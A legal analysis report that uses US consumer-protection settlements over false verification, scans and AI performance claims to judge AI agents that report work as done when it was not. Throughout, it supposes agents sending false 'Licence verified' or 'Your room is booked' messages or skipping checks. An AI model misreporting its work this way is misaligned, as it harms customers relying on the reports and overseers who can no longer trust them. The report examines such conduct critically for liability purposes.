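The FTC has brought several cases against companies that claimed to have checked something when they had checked only part of it or nothing at all. Six of them, settled between 2010 and 2024, concern privacy seals for websites, environmental certificates, computer scans and room listings. None involves an AI agent, but they show how the FTC applies Section 5 to a business that misreports its own work, and in some of them software delivered the false report. A homeowner who received a false "Licence verified" message would get more help from some of these cases than from others, mainly because the companies' claims were untrue for different reasons.

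### The reviews that TRUSTe skipped

TRUSTe sold privacy seals, badges that companies display on their websites to show that an outside body has examined how they handle personal data. Clicking a badge opened a page on TRUSTe's website that confirmed the seal and gave its validity date. TRUSTe scanned its clients' websites, interviewed the clients, collected documents and tested sites by hand. Its published rules required every participant to be recertified every year.

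The FTC alleged in *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015) that TRUSTe had skipped annual reviews over 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had written its annual recertification rule for clients but published it online, and the FTC treated the rule as a statement to consumers that TRUSTe reviewed every company with a seal each year. The skipped reviews made that statement false or misleading.

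When it announced the settlement, TRUSTe (2014) said that the missed reviews belonged to clients on multi-year agreements and made up less than 10% of the reviews it had scheduled. It also said that it had already fixed the process and added new controls. Given the number of missed reviews, that percentage implies that TRUSTe had scheduled more than 10,000. The FTC did not allege in its complaint that TRUSTe had skipped reviews on purpose, or that anyone there knew at the time that they had been missed.

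Of the six cases, TRUSTe's is the closest to an AI agent that does most of its jobs and skips a few. If a platform's agent searched the licence register for 92 electricians out of 100 and reported all 100 as verified, its record would look much like TRUSTe's. The FTC charged TRUSTe with deception over the reviews it had not done, even though it had done most of them and the agency did not allege that any of the unreviewed websites had mishandled personal data.

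TRUSTe's case differs from an agent's false report in two ways. TRUSTe made a general claim about what it did every year, while an agent's message usually describes a particular job. That should make a case against the agent's vendor easier, because the FTC would not have to infer from a general claim that the company said it had checked a specific electrician. But TRUSTe also missed reviews for about seven years, which gave it ample time to notice. A busy agent could skip 1,000 checks within a week, and a vendor that found and fixed the fault that quickly might well persuade the FTC not to act, even though its messages would have been just as false.

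The FTC announced that the settlement required TRUSTe to pay $200,000 and stop misrepresenting its certification process and timeline. It also had to keep comprehensive records of its work under a children's privacy program for ten years. The FTC (2015) approved the final order that March. A similar duty would presumably require an AI vendor to keep execution logs.

### Seals that overstated the check

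ControlScan, an Atlanta company that also sold website seals, often did some work before issuing one. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010), the FTC compared that work with the claims shoppers saw on the seals.

ControlScan checked a company's address, ownership and domain registration for the "Business Background Reviewed" seal. These checks did not cover information security, but shoppers who clicked on the seal read that their personal information was safe with the website. A company could earn the "Privacy Protected" seal by posting a privacy policy, without any review of what it did with people's data. A company without a privacy policy could get the "Privacy Reviewed" seal instead. The "Registered Member" seal went to websites that had failed ControlScan's own security scan because of an actual or potential severe vulnerability. They could display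 it indefinitely, and ControlScan did not check whether they were fixing the problem.

Each seal also displayed the current date, in most cases next to the word "verified," but ControlScan scanned websites at most once a week and did no continuing review for three of the five seals. The FTC charged the date display as a separate count of deception.

ControlScan's stamp displayed "verified" and the day's date, though nobody typed them and nothing connected them to a record of checks. An agent that writes "Search completed at 10:42" without searching has made the same kind of statement. However, somebody at ControlScan had chosen a stamp that would show the current date whether or not a check took place, whereas the agent's vendor may have wanted an accurate time.

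The ControlScan complaint also shows that a company can do real work and still misreport it. ControlScan did carry out background checks and weekly scans, but its claims were false because they described broader or more frequent checks than these. The home inspection vendor therefore could not defend "inspected, no defects" by showing that its agent had looked at some photographs of the roof. An agent that confirms an electrician's business address and then reports "Licence verified" would be making almost the same mistake as ControlScan.

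The FTC left some room for honest error. It accused ControlScan of claiming to have taken "reasonable steps" to verify each website, which is less than a guarantee. A company could argue that its agent took reasonable steps if the agent searched the correct register and found an entry the state had failed to update, but not if the agent never opened the register.

The settlement included a $750,000 judgment, but the FTC (2010) suspended it because ControlScan could not pay. The company's founder and former chief executive, Richard Stanton, gave up $102,000. ControlScan also had to notify the websites that had displayed its seals and require them to take the seals down. A similar notice requirement would suit false reports by AI agents well, because a homeowner who still believes that someone checked her electrician needs a correction more urgently than $25.

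### Certificates for everyone who paid

Tested Green did less verification than either of the seal companies. Its owner, Jeremy Ryan Claeys, sold environmental certificates from February 2009 to April 2010, charging $189.95 a year for "Rapid" certification and $549.95 for "Pro." The website told applicants that they would answer questions about their green activities, and that Pro applicants would also have to supply documents and might receive a site visit.

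According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Nonprofit Management LLC* (2011), applicants for Tested Green certification only had to give a name and address and pay by credit card. All 129 who paid received a certificate. Tested Green advertised itself as the country's leading certification program, with over 45,000 certifications, and said it was endorsed by two associations, both of which Claeys owned.

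At the advertised prices, Tested Green's 129 certificates would have brought in between about $24,500 and $71,000. The FTC acted despite the small amount, so a small AI vendor can't safely assume that it will escape attention. However, Tested Green had made itself conspicuous by repeatedly emailing about 30,000 people.

The businesses that bought certificates presumably knew that nobody had visited them or asked for documents. But their customers would see the Tested Green logo and could wrongly assume that someone had evaluated the business. The FTC explained in its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2011) that Tested Green had given these businesses the means to deceive others, the theory it later used against Rytr. Consumers also saw TRUSTe's and ControlScan's seals on the websites of paying clients.

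An ordinary false completion report misleads the person who paid for the work, so the certification cases are a closer comparison when the report is meant for someone else. Suppose a platform charges electricians for a "Licence verified" badge to put on their own websites, and its AI agent awards the badge to everyone who pays. Homeowners, unlike the electricians, would not know who is licensed, so the platform would be in much the same position as Tested Green.

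The order against Tested Green barred the company from misrepresenting whether, or how thoroughly, anyone had evaluated a product or business, and from giving others the means to make false statements. It required no payment. The FTC reported that the commissioners approved the final order 5-0.

### Computer scans with a predetermined result

In two later cases, software produced a false report about an individual customer's property. The software clearly resembled an AI agent in this respect, but the companies' conduct was much worse than a typical software error.

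From at least 2009 until late 2016, Office Depot and OfficeMax stores offered customers free computer check-ups. Employees ran PC Health Check, a program from the software company Support.com. The program began with questions about whether the computer had any of four problems: frequent pop-ups, slowness, virus warnings or crashes. It then appeared to run a scan.

The FTC alleged that the two companies had configured the program to report malware symptoms or infections whenever the customer answered yes to at least one question, and that the scan had no effect on that result. Its complaint, *Federal Trade Commission v. Office Depot* (2019), described the program as a sales tool for diagnostic and repair services that could cost hundreds of dollars. Support.com's staff performed the services remotely, and the two companies shared the proceeds.

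In 2012 an OfficeMax employee complained to corporate managers, "I cannot justify lying to a customer or being TRICKED into lying". According to an FTC article for businesses, Office Depot kept telling its staff to turn at least half of all runs of the program into sales and paid extra commission to those who met their weekly goals. It suspended the program only after a Seattle-area television station reported that stores were claiming to find malware on brand-new computers.

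Support.com and Office Depot divided the work much as a vendor and a deployer of an AI agent do. Support.com supplied the program, and Office Depot used it to serve its own customers under its own name. The FTC charged Office Depot with making the false statements and Support.com with providing the means. Office Depot paid $25 million and Support.com $10 million. The order also required Office Depot to ensure that its current and future software providers did not make similar misrepresentations, which obliged it to supervise them. A letting agency that buys an AI agent to check tradespeople is under no such order, but it could expect the FTC to ask whether it had supervised its supplier.

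AI agents can also cause the problem described in the OfficeMax employee's complaint. Letting agency staff who forward an AI agent's false "Licence verified" message to a landlord may believe it, just as some shop assistants presumably believed the scan.

Office Depot's customers got most of the money back. The FTC sent 541,247 checks averaging $63.35, totaling about $34 million. Few of them would have found it worthwhile to sue for that amount.

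The second scanning case concerned Restoro and Reimage, two related companies in Cyprus. The FTC (2024) alleged that they used fake Microsoft Windows warnings to persuade people to scan their computers. The scan typically reported serious problems, whatever state the computer was in. The companies then sold software to fix these problems for $27 to $58, and gave buyers a phone number for activating it. When buyers called, telemarketers claimed that the software could not fix everything and offered a technician's help for hundreds of dollars more.

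FTC investigators tested the scans on a computer that had antivirus software and no performance or security issues. The Restoro scan reported 552 issues. Five weeks later, the Reimage scan reported 1,244 on the same computer, according to Courthouse News' *FTC targets online computer repair tool scams Restoro and Reimage*. The investigators made four undercover purchases, and each time a telemarketer told them the computer had problems. Visa, payment processors and a company Reimage had hired to certify its services had been issuing warnings since October 2018.

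The two companies agreed to pay $26 million. In March 2025 the FTC announced that it was sending more than $25.5 million of this to consumers, according to its page on the case.

### What the scanning cases can prove about an agent

A vendor could fairly object to a regulator comparing its agent to PC Health Check. Somebody designed that program to show a malware warning whenever a box was ticked. An agent may write "Your room is booked" after an error message without anyone having decided that it should, and it may handle the next booking correctly. Although the FTC does not have to prove intent, the deliberate design and the ignored warnings about the program probably influenced both its decision to sue and the sums it obtained.

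That answer weakens once the vendor knows that its agent invents results. If the vendor keeps selling the service unchanged, its position starts to resemble Office Depot's after 2012.

The scans reported problems that did not exist so that companies could sell repairs, whereas a company that falsely reports success can keep its fee without doing the work. A false alarm leads the customer to make an unnecessary purchase, while a false all-clear leaves them with no apparent reason to take precautions. The false all-clear is also harder to expose, because a virus warning on a brand-new computer looks suspicious but a home inspection report of "no defects" does not, especially if the house looks sound.

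Even so, investigators could test an agent much as they tested Restoro. They could pay the home-repair platform to check an electrician whose licence they knew had expired. If the agent replied "Licence verified," they could show that the statement was false without the execution log, but they would need the log to find out whether the agent had searched at all.

Investigators would probably have to make far more than four purchases. The scans gave false results so regularly that a few attempts were enough, but an agent might misreport only one check in a hundred. If each check is independent, the probability of seeing no false report in *n* purchases is 0.99ⁿ. For four purchases that is about 96%, so the investigators would most likely find nothing wrong. They would need about 300 purchases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one false report. At $25 each, these would cost $7,500, which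 a regulator can afford but an individual customer is unlikely to spend. Demanding the company's logs would still be more efficient.

### Roomster's verified listings

Of the claims in these cases, the one made by Roomster, a website for finding rooms and roommates, is worded most like the licence check. Roomster charged people for access to listings that it claimed were verified, authentic and available. According to the FTC, which sued with the attorneys general of six states in August 2022, the listings were often fake. Roomster misled the people who paid it, unlike the sellers of the seals and certificates, whose buyers were not the ones misled.

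Besides challenging the word "verified," the FTC and the states accused Roomster and its owners of buying fake reviews and using phony listings on sites such as Craigslist to attract customers. An AI vendor could reasonably point out that its own false reports involved no such scheme. Roomster's claim about verification also helped sell access, so the FTC did not have to rely on a statement made after the customer had paid.

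Roomster is still useful because a judge ruled on some of the arguments. In *F.T.C. v. Roomster Corp* (2023), a federal court in New York refused to dismiss the complaint, which allowed the plaintiffs to proceed. At that stage, the court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling did not establish that Roomster had failed to verify anything.

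Roomster argued that the FTC could not seek an injunction over conduct that had already stopped, and said it had removed certain false verification statements before the lawsuit. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act covers companies that are breaking the law or are about to. According to MediaPost's *Judge Sides With FTC In Battle Over Fake Reviews*, the judge rejected Roomster's argument partly because the FTC had alleged continuing violations. The same argument would appeal to an AI vendor that had fixed its agent before the regulator acted.

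A vendor with clear evidence of a lasting repair would have a stronger version of the argument, but the FTC might still act against it. The FTC can also bring an administrative case, inside the agency, when it has reason to believe that a company has broken the law in the past. It did this with TRUSTe, and issued the complaint more than two years after the last skipped review it cited, which dated from January 2013.

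The Roomster case settled in August 2023. National Law Review's *NY AG and FTC Secure $1.6m from Online Apartment Finder* (2023) reported that the company and its owners paid $1.6 million. They also accepted a permanent ban on buying consumer reviews. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) names the company and its two owners, John Shriber and Roman Zaks. Claeys and Stanton also had to accept orders in their own names. The founders of a small AI company could face the same treatment if they controlled the false claims or knew of them, and closing the company would not release them from such an order.

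### The limits of settlements as precedent

All six cases ended in consent orders, which bind the companies that agreed to them but do not decide what the law requires of anyone else. When the FTC announced the ControlScan settlement, it said that such agreements are not an admission of a violation. The accounts of what the companies did are mostly the FTC's allegations, which no court tested at trial. TRUSTe confirmed that it had missed reviews, but it could have settled for many reasons, including the cost of a long dispute over $200,000.

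A vendor could therefore argue in court that the TRUSTe settlement proves very little about an AI agent that skips some of its tasks. The FTC would have to rely on the wording of Section 5 and on earlier court decisions, many of which favor it. The settlements would show at most that the FTC has read the law the same way for years. They also do not expose other companies to civil penalties for knowingly repeating a condemned practice, because none of the six orders was litigated.

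The settlements are more reliable as a guide to what the FTC will pursue. The commissioners voted unanimously for the settlements with ControlScan, Tested Green, TRUSTe, Office Depot and Support.com, and Restoro and Reimage, although Maureen Ohlhausen dissented in part over TRUSTe. These votes span 14 years and several changes of leadership. By contrast, two of the five commissioners opposed the case against Rytr, which the agency later abandoned. The commissioners seem to disagree much less about false claims to have done a check than about tools that other people might misuse.

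The payments are a poor guide to what the FTC could win today. It brought the ControlScan and Office Depot cases under Section 13(b), before the AMG decision ruled out monetary relief under that section. The Restoro case came later, but the FTC also accused those companies of breaking its Telemarketing Sales Rule, and a rule violation lets the agency seek refunds another way. A written message from an AI agent would not normally count as telemarketing. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the six states in the Roomster case sued under their own consumer laws, so the claim for money did not depend on the FTC's powers alone. A company can still agree to pay in a settlement, but it now has less reason to offer $25 million.

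An order has its greatest effect on later violations. TRUSTe paid $200,000, less than $200 for each review it skipped. Once its order became final, each violation of the order could bring a civil penalty of up to $16,000, the maximum at the time, so another 1,000 violations could in theory have cost it $16 million. An AI vendor under a similar order could face a penalty for each false report its agent sent, and an agent could send 1,000 of them far more quickly than TRUSTe skipped its reviews.

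## Advertising that promises what an agent can do

A travel site might advertise to potential customers that "Our agent books your trip for you," and later tell one of them, "Your room is booked." The advertisement describes what the AI agent can do, while the report describes a single booking. A false report harms the traveller who has no room. An advertisement can be unlawful even if the customer who read it got exactly the room she wanted, because it influenced her decision to buy before the agent had done anything.

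The rule of substantiation requires an advertiser to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. In a policy statement attached to a 1984 decision, the FTC reasons that an objective claim about a product implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it, and that consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller had none. A site that advertises "99% reliable" without measuring its reliability has therefore misled all its customers about its evidence, including those whose bookings went through.

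The FTC's remedies can also cover satisfied customers. Its order in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* required a company that had advertised a "robot lawyer" to notify everyone who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, whether or not the service had worked for them. A private suit is less promising for a customer whose booking succeeded, because she probably lost nothing unless she can show that she paid extra for the promised reliability.

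Advertisements are also easier for a regulator to investigate than an agent's reports of completed work. To prove that a report was false, the regulator usually needs the record of that particular errand. It can challenge a claim such as "99% reliable" by writing to the company and asking what evidence the company had when it first published the claim. If the company had none, the regulator has most of what it needs to prove its case.

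### What counts as a reasonable basis

The FTC expects advertisers to have evidence for the objective claims in their ads, including implied claims if the interpretation is reasonable. "Books your trip for you" is an objective claim, and it may also imply that the agent usually succeeds and that the customer doesn't need to supervise it. "Your tireless travel companion" needs no evidence because it makes no objective claim.

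How much evidence a company needs depends first on what its advertisement says or implies about proof. A vendor that writes "independent tests show 99% accuracy" must have independent tests that show it. The standard is often more flexible for claims that do not refer to any support, according to notes on advertising law from the US advertisers' association ANA (2024). The claim "99% reliable" falls between these two cases because it mentions no test, but readers may well assume that someone measured the rate.

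If an advertisement implies no particular level of proof, the FTC weighs six factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and the amount of evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. The cost factor works against most vendors of AI agents because their evidence is inexpensive to gather. A booking site can compare its agent's reports with the hotels' replies it already holds, whereas a drug company may need an expensive clinical trial. The consequences vary more and can range from an evening spoiled by a false restaurant confirmation to a couple buying a house with a failing roof because of a false "no defects" report.

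ANA considers the expert view typically the most important factor, but it is also the one on which vendors will find the least guidance. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring says the standards for AI performance claims are still developing and expects them to require information about how the company trained and tested the model.

A company must have its evidence before the advertisement runs. A vendor that advertises its agent as "99% reliable" and tests it only after receiving a letter from the FTC has broken the rule, even if the agent turns out to be right 99.3% of the time. The FTC may still consider later evidence when it decides whether to sue, assesses the evidence the company had at the start, or decides how broad an order should be. It often considers a complaint inappropriate if the claim has turned out to be true, but it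 will not delay a case while a company puts its evidence together.

Advertising for an AI agent can also become outdated, because a vendor may change the underlying model several times a year without changing the advertisement. The FTC's August 2025 order in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* requires the company to have adequate evidence every time it repeats a claim, and that evidence must be timely as well as sufficient in quality and quantity. The DoNotPay order, issued seven months earlier, does not mention timeliness. Neither order binds other companies, but a test of the model a booking site used in March is weak support for a claim about its replacement in September.

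### Scores for a different job

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for deciding whether a person or an AI model had written a text. The company advertised 98.3% accuracy and for a time charged $49 a month for unlimited use. Students in Norway had made the model behind the tool for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use, and Workado had not trained it further.

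The students had trained the model on research paper abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other ordinary prose, but Workado never tested the tool on such text. According to the FTC's complaint, the company took its 98.3% figure from the students' published results for academic writing. In the same results, the model's best overall accuracy on non-academic text was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

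The two lower figures measure different things. Overall accuracy includes the human-written texts that the model correctly identified, so a tool can score fairly well while missing almost half of the AI-written texts its customers bought it to find. The FTC called this "barely better than a coin toss."

A vendor of AI agents could easily repeat Workado's mistake. A home-repair platform would do so if it advertised "99.8% honest reports" based on the 0.18% rate that Anthropic measured during training, because Anthropic measured that rate on different tasks.

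Workado paid nothing, but it had to email its subscribers about the settlement. It must also keep detailed records of its tests, including why it thinks the test data suit the way customers will use the product. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to also require independent testing, but the agency declined, so a vendor can apparently rely on its own tests if they are good enough.

DoNotPay charged $36 every two months for a chatbot that it called "the world's first robot lawyer," and it promised "ironclad" demand letters. The FTC alleged that the company's employees had not checked the quality of the documents that most of its legal features produced, and that it had not hired lawyers to do so. A customer who wanted to sue over an assault could enter only a short phrase about the incident, which the service turned into a half-page letter.

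One DoNotPay feature resembles the home inspection example. The company advertised that it could check a small business's website for hundreds of violations of federal and state law, using only the customer's email address. The FTC alleged that the tool did no such analysis. It charged this claim separately and only as false, while it charged the comparison with a human lawyer as false or unsubstantiated. The difference matters to a vendor because evidence gathered later cannot make a false claim true, but it might persuade the FTC to drop a complaint about missing proof.

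DoNotPay paid $193,000, and the FTC's order against it also covers any claim that its products perform a professional service as a professional would. The order defines professional services broadly enough to include accounting, engineering and research. The FTC treated the case as an advertising case, although the State Bar of California had separately accused the company of practising law without a licence. An inspection vendor that advertises "as thorough as a qualified surveyor" should expect a similar question about how it compared its service with a surveyor's.

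### Claims that the company's own evidence contradicted

AccessiBe sold software that it claimed would make any website comply with the international guidelines on access for people with disabilities, but its own tests contradicted its advertising. A customer pasted in one line of code and paid $490 a year for a small site. AccessiBe promised that an AI process would complete the work within 48 hours and rescan the site every day to keep it compliant.

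The FTC alleged in its complaint, *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc. and accessiBe Ltd*, that the company's own testers had found errors on nearly all the websites they examined. On some sites that ran accessiBe's software, blind visitors using a screen reader could not leave a search box or pick a reservation date. For photographs of filet mignon and bison, they heard descriptions such as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate."

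AccessiBe's promise resembles a false completion report in two ways. A site is compliant only if it meets every relevant requirement at the chosen level, so even a large amount of genuine work could not make the claim true while any requirement remains unmet. And a sighted shop owner would seldom notice the remaining errors, just as a homeowner cannot see whether anyone searched the register. The FTC also cited experts who believe that automated tools cannot establish compliance without manual testing by people. A vendor of agents has a similar problem if its only evidence of completed work is the agent's own account.

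The company disclosed some limits, for example that the basic product did not fix PDF files or videos, but the FTC alleged that it had buried these disclosures in its terms of service, blog posts and minor web pages. The final order required accessiBe to pay $1 million and barred it from claiming that its automated products can make any site compliant unless it has evidence to support the claim. The payment also settled charges that accessiBe had passed off paid articles as independent reviews.

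Evolv's case shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. The company sold AI-powered scanners to more than 800 schools and, according to the FTC, claimed they would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone used to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, which led to a 50% false alarm rate.

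An agent's vendor can make the same tradeoff. It can program the agent to report failure whenever the evidence is unclear, which reduces false confirmations but leaves more customers with valid bookings unconfirmed. An advertisement that quotes only the better of the two error rates may be accurate and still mislead. The court order that the FTC obtained through its *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) lists detection accuracy and false alarm rates separately and requires Evolv to have evidence for claims about either.

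The order also let certain schools cancel their contracts. This remedy would also be useful to a business that has signed a contract of several years for an unreliable agent. One of the five commissioners supported the complaint but objected to letting the schools cancel (Holyoak, 2024).

### An agent sold as a replacement for staff

The FTC's case against Air AI is the most relevant to this report because the company sold an AI agent. DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025) says it may be the first consumer protection action over the marketing of AI agents. Air AI advertised that its software could hold long phone conversations, act on its own across more than 5,000 applications, and replace sales staff.

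In a complaint filed in August 2025, the FTC alleged that the software often could not place calls, schedule appointments or record an email address. Customers had to write answers in advance to every question a caller might ask. Some reportedly lost as much as $250,000.

In March 2026, the FTC filed an *Unopposed Motion to Enter into Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2026), asking a federal court in Arizona to approve a settlement. The proposed order contains an $18 million judgment, but the FTC agreed to suspend all but $50,000 of it because the defendants could not pay. The order would also ban them from selling business opportunities and from misrepresenting any goods or services they sell.

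The case is a weaker precedent for booking agents than its facts suggest. Much of it concerned promises of large earnings and refunds that customers never received. The FTC also relied on its rules for telemarketing and business opportunities, which would not normally apply to a travel app that people buy online. The agency did not allege that the software had reported appointments that did not exist. Air AI does show, however, that the FTC will test a claim of autonomy against ordinary tasks. A vendor whose agent "handles everything" should at least know how often it succeeds in making the booking.

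These cases continued after the administration changed. When the FTC announced DoNotPay's settlement in September 2024, Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books." The commissioners under her successor unanimously approved the Workado and accessiBe orders and brought the case against Air AI.

### Ten thousand bookings

Customers can't judge an advertised reliability figure unless the company explains what it counted. The Texas attorney general addressed this problem in a September 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed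 to explain how it defines and calculates any such measure it advertises.

Very low error rates are also expensive to prove. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, a company would have to review about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

A booking agent's claims are more modest, but the choice of measure matters just as much. Suppose a travel site's agent handles 10,000 booking requests. It completes 9,200, reports that it failed on 500 and falsely confirms the other 300.

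| | Agent confirmed a booking | Agent admitted failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking exists | 9,200 | 0 | 9,200 |
| No booking | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

Engineers call such a table a confusion matrix, and Workado must now keep one among its records. This table gives at least three accurate percentages. The agent completes 92% of requests (9,200 of 10,000). Its reports are true 97% of the time (9,700 of 10,000, including the 500 in which it admits failure). When it confirms a booking, the booking exists 96.8% of the time (9,200 of 9,500).

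The claim "99% reliable" is false by all three measures. To make it true of confirmations alone, the site would have to cut false confirmations from 300 to 92. Even then, many travellers would take "reliable" to mean that the agent gets them a room, which it would still do only 92% of the time. Any 99% claim should therefore state clearly that it covers only the accuracy of confirmations.

The site might have believed its claim after a small test. If it had checked 50 confirmations, the chance of finding no false ones would have been about one in five, so such a result would be poor evidence for the 99% claim. The FTC's July 2026 proposal would not help the site either, since it treats misstatements about how often hallucinations occur as potentially deceptive.

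"Books in seconds" is harder to judge, because the table contains no times. If nearly all of the 9,200 successful bookings in the logs took less than a minute, the claim is probably defensible as a description of speed. But the site has to measure the time until the hotel confirms the room. If it measures only until the agent sends its message, the 300 false confirmations will count as fast bookings, and they may be among the fastest because the agent skipped the work.

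"Every booking verified" fails for a different reason. A traveller would understand it to mean that the site checks with the hotel before confirming a room, and a working check would have caught the 300 false confirmations. Few customers would read "booking" to mean only a genuine one. The site could use that reading to argue that all 9,200 bookings were genuine, but it would make the claim empty. Because of the word "every," a single false confirmation would disprove the claim, though the FTC would be very unlikely to sue over one in 10,000.

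If the site withheld each confirmation until the hotel returned a booking number, this last claim would be true, and the site would report the 300 failed bookings as failures instead of falsely confirming them. The completion rate would still be 92%, so advertising the service as "99% reliable" would remain risky. The claim "we confirm only what the hotel has confirmed" would be accurate and might appeal more to a nervous traveller.

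An average success rate can also hide large differences between types of request. If all 800 failures came from 2,000 requests for small independent hotels, customers who wanted those hotels would get a room only 60% of the time, while everyone else would always get one. A company could not rely on the overall 92% in an advertisement aimed at people who want small hotels.

### Suits by competitors

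A rival booking site that loses customers to an agent advertised as "99% reliable" can sue without waiting for the FTC to act. The Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute, also lets businesses sue over false advertising. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Stockton, the rival must show that the advertisement made a false or misleading statement of fact, and that the statement deceived or tended to deceive a substantial part of its audience, was likely to influence purchases, entered interstate commerce, and caused or was likely to cause the rival lost sales or damaged goodwill.

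Customers cannot sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court limited these suits to plaintiffs with a commercial interest in their sales or reputation, which excludes a traveller who merely bought a disappointing service.

A competitor also has a heavier burden of proof than the FTC, because it generally has to prove that the claim is false, not just that the advertiser had no evidence for it. The main exception is a claim such as "tests prove," which the competitor can defeat by showing that the tests don't prove it. But a competitor has the money to run its own test. If it made 300 bookings through the site's agent, it could expect about 24 failures, compared with three if "99% reliable" were true. It could also demand the site's logs once the suit was under way.

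The false statement must appear in "commercial advertising or promotion," so the Act probably does not cover an agent's report to one customer. Courts ask whether the speaker was trying to win business and whether the statement reached enough of the buying public. In *Fashion Boutique of Short Hills v. Fendi USA* (2002), a federal appeals court held that 27 disparaging remarks, which a boutique attributed to Fendi's shop staff, were too few in a market of thousands of customers to count as advertising or promotion.

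"Your room is booked" is less like advertising than those remarks were, because it tells someone who has already chosen the service about her own order. Three hundred such messages would reach more people than the remarks about the boutique, but they would still not be an attempt to sell anything. The hotel would face the same obstacle if it sued because travellers it had turned away blamed it for losing their bookings. A plaintiff would have a stronger argument that the message was advertising if it added "Another perfect booking! Upgrade to Premium".

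A completion rate on the site's home page is advertising, since the site publishes it to attract customers. If the site calculates the rate from its agent's own messages, it will count all 9,500 confirmations, including the false ones, as completed bookings and advertise a rate of 95% when the true rate is 92%. A rival could sue over that number, but it would have to persuade the court that a difference of three percentage points was enough to influence travellers' choices.

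## Charging for a service that was not performed

Suppose the home-repair platform's agent crashes before it reaches the licence register. It sends the homeowner no message, so it never falsely reports a completed search, but the platform keeps the $25 she paid for one. Her lawyer might argue that the charge itself implied the search was finished. She may not need that argument, because taking money for undone work can be unlawful even if nobody made a false statement.

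The same rules help a customer who did receive a false report, because she can focus on whether the work was done rather than on how a reasonable person would have understood the message.

### The US unfairness test

In a 1980 letter to two senators, the FTC set out its three-part test for unfairness: the injury must be substantial, consumers must have no reasonable way to avoid it, and no benefit may outweigh it. Congress wrote the test into the FTC Act in 1994. According to a 2003 FTC speech, the agency almost entirely avoided unfairness cases in the 1990s, but it later returned to them.

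Substantial injury usually means lost money. The homeowner's $25 could count if the platform had kept the same fee from many other customers.

The FTC would be objecting only to keeping the fee after a search has failed, which does not benefit customers. The platform might answer that automation lets it charge $25 for a check that would cost $60 from a human clerk, but that real benefit comes from using an agent, which the FTC would not be challenging. The agency also weighs the cost of a remedy, including extra paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate. Here the platform would only have to make the charge depend on its log showing a successful search.

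The FTC normally expects customers to avoid losses by choosing well among sellers, but the homeowner could not do so because she had no way to see which platforms really search the register. In its 1980 letter, the FTC acknowledged that people can in some sense avoid any injury, for example by hiring experts or suing, but said this may be too expensive to be practical. Paying a second person to check a $25 search would make little sense.

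If the agent had written "I could not reach the register, tap here for a refund," the homeowner could easily have avoided the loss. Because it wrote "Licence verified" instead, she had no reason to ask for her money back. A false completion report therefore makes an unfairness case easier to prove, although the case does not require one.

### Credit monitoring that never started

The closest precedents involve banks. The CFPB uses the same three elements to enforce a ban on unfair practices in consumer finance. Between 2005 and 2012, JPMorgan Chase sold identity protection for a monthly fee. Its vendors were supposed to check each customer's credit information daily at three credit reporting agencies, which they could do only with the customer's authorisation. Some customers never sent the authorisation form, or sent it late. In other cases, an agency could not match the customer's details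 to its records. Chase charged all of these customers the full fee anyway.

CFPB's *Consent Order* (2013) put the injury at a minimum of $270 million in fees and over-limit charges, plus more than $39 million in interest, across more than 2.1 million people, or roughly $147 each. The CFPB found the billing unfair because Chase had accepted monthly payments while failing to provide the monitoring, customers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and nothing outweighed it. It also found that the bank's compliance checks and supervision of vendors had failed to catch the billing, but it did not find that Chase had deceived anyone or meant to overcharge. Besides repaying customers, Chase had to pay a $20 million penalty.

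Chase might have argued that customers could have avoided the loss by returning the form. The order does not explain why this argument would fail, but a CFPB press release about a similar case suggests a reason: customers may have believed that the monitoring had already started. A homeowner who reads "Licence verified" is in an even stronger position, because she has no form to return and has been told that the work is done.

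The refund terms are also useful for AI cases because they applied regardless of who caused the failure. Chase had to repay customers who did not receive the monitoring, whether because an agency could not match their details or "for any other reason." By the same reasoning, a travel site could not keep a booking fee just because the hotel's reservation system had caused the error.

Bank of America's case was similar but larger. CFPB's *Consent Order* (2014) found that from 2000 to 2011 the bank billed about 1.5 million people at least $459 million for credit monitoring and credit reports that they were not fully receiving. The order also found deceptive telemarketing of a different product, which let customers ask the bank to cancel some of their card debt after events such as losing a job. The CFPB attributed $268 million of the $727 million in relief it announced to the deceptive marketing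 and $459 million to the unperformed services, so most of the relief did not depend on a misleading statement.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, found the same billing unfair under Section 5 of the FTC Act in its *Consent Order* (2014). Section 5 matters to AI vendors because the FTC can enforce it against most businesses, whereas the CFPB's powers concern financial products and would not normally cover a hotel booking or a licence check. The OCC also ordered Bank of America to refund the full fee for any period in which a customer was not getting the proper benefits, even if the customer was getting some of them. A vendor whose agent inspected half a house should therefore not assume that it could keep half the fee.

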